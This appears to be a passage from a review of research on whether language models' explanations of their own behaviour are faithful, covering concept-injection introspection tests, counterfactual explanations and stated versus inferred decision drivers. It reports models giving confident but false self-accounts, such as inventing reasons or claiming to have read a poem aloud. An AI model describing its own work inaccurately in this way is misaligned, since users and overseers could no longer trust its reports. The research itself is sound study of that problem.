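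Song and colleagues measured each model's grammatical preferences by comparing the probabilities it gave to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. If models consult their own states, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. They found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The researchers also found no advantage in a second experiment, about which word should come next.

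The control for similarity is an improvement, but the questions weren't about the models. A model can identify which sentence is better English from what it has learned about grammar, so it doesn't need to consult its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also tested models that had no training in predicting themselves, and they accept that other settings might give a positive result. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

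Lindsey accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models' behavior, but attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, not to awareness of its processing. The test that swapped explanations between models is consistent with this, since a model's own explanations helped predictors only slightly more than another model's did.

### Concepts planted in a model's activations

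Lindsey tested this more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it detected the change. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as dust, he asked the model about dust, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

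A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first might have worked out the answer by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't push it towards saying yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports.

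Most trials still failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The result also depended on telling the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the concept. Models that had received only pre-training reported detecting a concept no more often when one had been injected than when none had.

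Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- That dependence must not run through text the model has already written.
- The model must represent the state as its own state before reporting it, and not merely feel a pull towards a word.

His experiments support the first three for the successful trials, but he has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

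*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the researchers removed the injected pattern before asking about it. The text of the conversation was identical with and without an injection, yet with some prompts the models' responses still carried information about whether an injection had occurred and which concept it contained. The paper's modest explanation is that the planted representation persists and later processing reads it. The paper also suggests a less loaded name for the ability, "concept-specific intervention reporting".

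These results are evidence that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal states, but much weaker evidence that its explanations do. Detecting an injected concept only requires noticing that it is present, whereas an explanation has to identify what led to an answer. When Lindsey made a model accept a word it would otherwise have disowned, the model invented a reason for having said it. He also warns that models' descriptions of how an injected concept feels may be embellishment, even when they name the concept correctly.

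### What would have changed the answer

One way to explain a decision is to say what would have changed it. For example, a model might rate a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and explain that it would have rated him low-risk at 110. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on explanations of this kind.

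The researchers used simple questions about heart disease, house prices and income. In the income task, the model saw only a person's age and education and had to say whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked it about all 1,920 possible combinations of age and education, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

When the researchers asked what would have changed an answer, the models nearly always named a change that worked, with an average success rate of 97% in the income task. But the changes were often so large that they revealed little. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the biggest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the average success rate in the income task fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little.

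Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the models' failures. The models' answers were fairly stable, and 91% of the changes that had failed for one Llama model still failed under 50 rewordings of the question. The stronger models were also good at judging which of several changes was smallest. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. None of the 30 chains of thought that the researchers read from a DeepSeek model considered what the model's own answer would be, and many treated the question as if it were about some other system. Prompting the model to predict its own answer step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

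A loan officer may know that she refused an application because the income was too low without knowing exactly what income would have been enough. Similarly, the models may have had some access to their reasons despite these failures. But they gave precise and often false descriptions of their own behaviour when they could have answered "I don't know". Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward models for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. Karvonen and colleagues later had some success with training that does.

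### The attribute a model names

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reason a model gives for a choice with the reason that best explains its pattern of choices. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute:

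logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on attribute f, β_f is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ allows for a general preference for one label. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

In an invented example, β₀ is zero and drug A has these advantages and disadvantages:

| Attribute | Weight | Difference in levels | Contribution |
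|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Durability | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, which gives a 79% chance that the model chooses A. The inferred driver is efficacy. If the model's explanation is "durability", Freedman and Toni count this as a mismatch, although durability contributed almost as much.

Across eight model settings, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the models named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. The 61.0% figure probably understates how well the models did. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its driver supports the option the model rejected, so a mismatch is expected. Close calls like the one in the example also add mismatches. When the comparison was based on the model's actual choice, the mismatch rate was 42% for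 the closest quarter of cases and 11% for the clearest quarter.

Freedman and Toni also examined 314 mismatches by removing one attribute from the problem at a time. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So when the formula and the model disagreed, the formula was usually the better guide to what had affected the choice. But when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in only about 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

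Freedman and Toni also gave the same problems to the same models in a new conversation and asked how decisive each attribute was, without asking for a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the one inferred to have driven the original choice 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute named by a model that had just chosen. Making the choice seems to have given the models no better information about it than considering the problem afresh. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's claim about people.

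Models have done better at reporting weights that researchers trained them to use. Lindsey describes how Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its own choices, and further training improved its reports. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about what usually matters. This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of its decisions can draw on what guides them, although it concerns the model's general policy and not its reason for a particular choice.

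### Reports that change with a tool's description

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested models' reports about their current state. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With each action, they had to rate their discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They also had a tool described as resetting their internal state and relieving strain, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

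After using the reset tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none had completed the task. A tool that only reported the system's status had a much smaller effect, and none on Opus 4.5. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when the tool's message didn't mention relief. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress didn't remove the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, while Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

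Szeider proposes that a faithful report should stay the same when only the wording around a task changes. But he recognises that the wording may have changed the model's internal state. A report can therefore fail his test without being unfaithful, just as a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill is not misreporting her pain. The models' ratings may have been accurate reports of a state that the description had altered, or they may just have been text that suited the description. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, but they do show that such reports are a poor guide to how a task is going.

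### A minimal criterion for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They illustrate it with two examples from Google's Gemini models.

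In the first example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had brainstormed, pictured elephants on the savanna, and read the poem aloud several times. It cannot read aloud, and the version they used did not draft its answers before giving them. Some of its other claims could be true on a generous reading. For example, it said it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in its first lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan do not count the report as introspection, because they think Gemini was most likely imitating how people describe writing poems.

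The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens and that Gemini cannot read. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. It correctly answered "low" after writing that elephants are the largest land animals, and "high" after writing about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love. Gemini was not always right, but Comșa and Shanahan accept the successful cases as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgment.

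Anyone else could have made the same judgment by reading the sentence. Lindsey's third condition excludes such cases, since the information reaches the report only through the model's own text. Comșa and Shanahan accept them because, on some accounts, people also learn about their own minds by interpreting themselves as they interpret others. The table compares four kinds of report.

| Report by a model | Accurate | Depends on the state described | Independent of the model's earlier text |
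|---|---|---|---|
| It read its poem aloud | No | No | Does not apply |
| It is a transformer | Yes | No, if it learned this in training | Does not apply |
| Its temperature is low | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| It detects a planted concept | Sometimes | Yes, in the successful trials | Yes |

Critics who think faithfulness requires belief mean that a faithful explanation states what the explainer believed and acted on. To use Comșa and Shanahan's definition as a test of whether an explanation can be judged faithful or unfaithful in this sense, they would have to drop its accuracy requirement. If only accurate reports could be judged, no explanation could be unfaithful.

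The critics could keep only the causal requirement, that a system's reports normally depend on the states they describe. A fuel gauge connected to the tank meets this requirement even if it sometimes sticks and gives a wrong reading. The painted gauge in a toy car doesn't meet it, and so isn't wrong about anything. On this version, a model's explanations could be faithful or unfaithful only if they normally depended on the states they describe.

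It is unclear how broadly to apply the requirement. The shoppers' reports did not depend at all on the effect of position, so on a narrow reading their explanations would be like the painted gauge, although they were plainly wrong. On a broad reading, people pass because they can often say why they did something, but a model might pass merely because it can sometimes detect a planted concept. A sensible compromise is to ask whether a system's explanations of its choices generally depend on the considerations that led to those choices. Plunkett's experiment suggests that a model's explanations can depend on them, at least after training, while Freedman and Toni's results suggest that in ordinary use they do so only weakly.

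Even this version doesn't mention belief. Comșa and Shanahan speak of "internal states" partly to avoid implying that models are conscious, and a temperature setting isn't something a model takes to be true. Critics would have to add the requirement that the explanation depend on a belief the model acted on, which again raises the question of whether models have beliefs. But they wouldn't need Lindsey's third condition. A woman who checks her diary to find out why she turned down a job can still explain her decision faithfully, and so could a model that rereads its chain of thought, if the text records what led to its decision.

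Researchers could test for the strong sense more directly by implanting facts, as Slocum and colleagues did when they taught Llama a false baking temperature. Suppose a model is trained to accept that a certain district often floods, and it refuses a mortgage there that the original model would have approved. Researchers could check whether the model cites flooding when it explains that refusal, and whether it leaves flooding out when it explains refusing another mortgage for a different reason.
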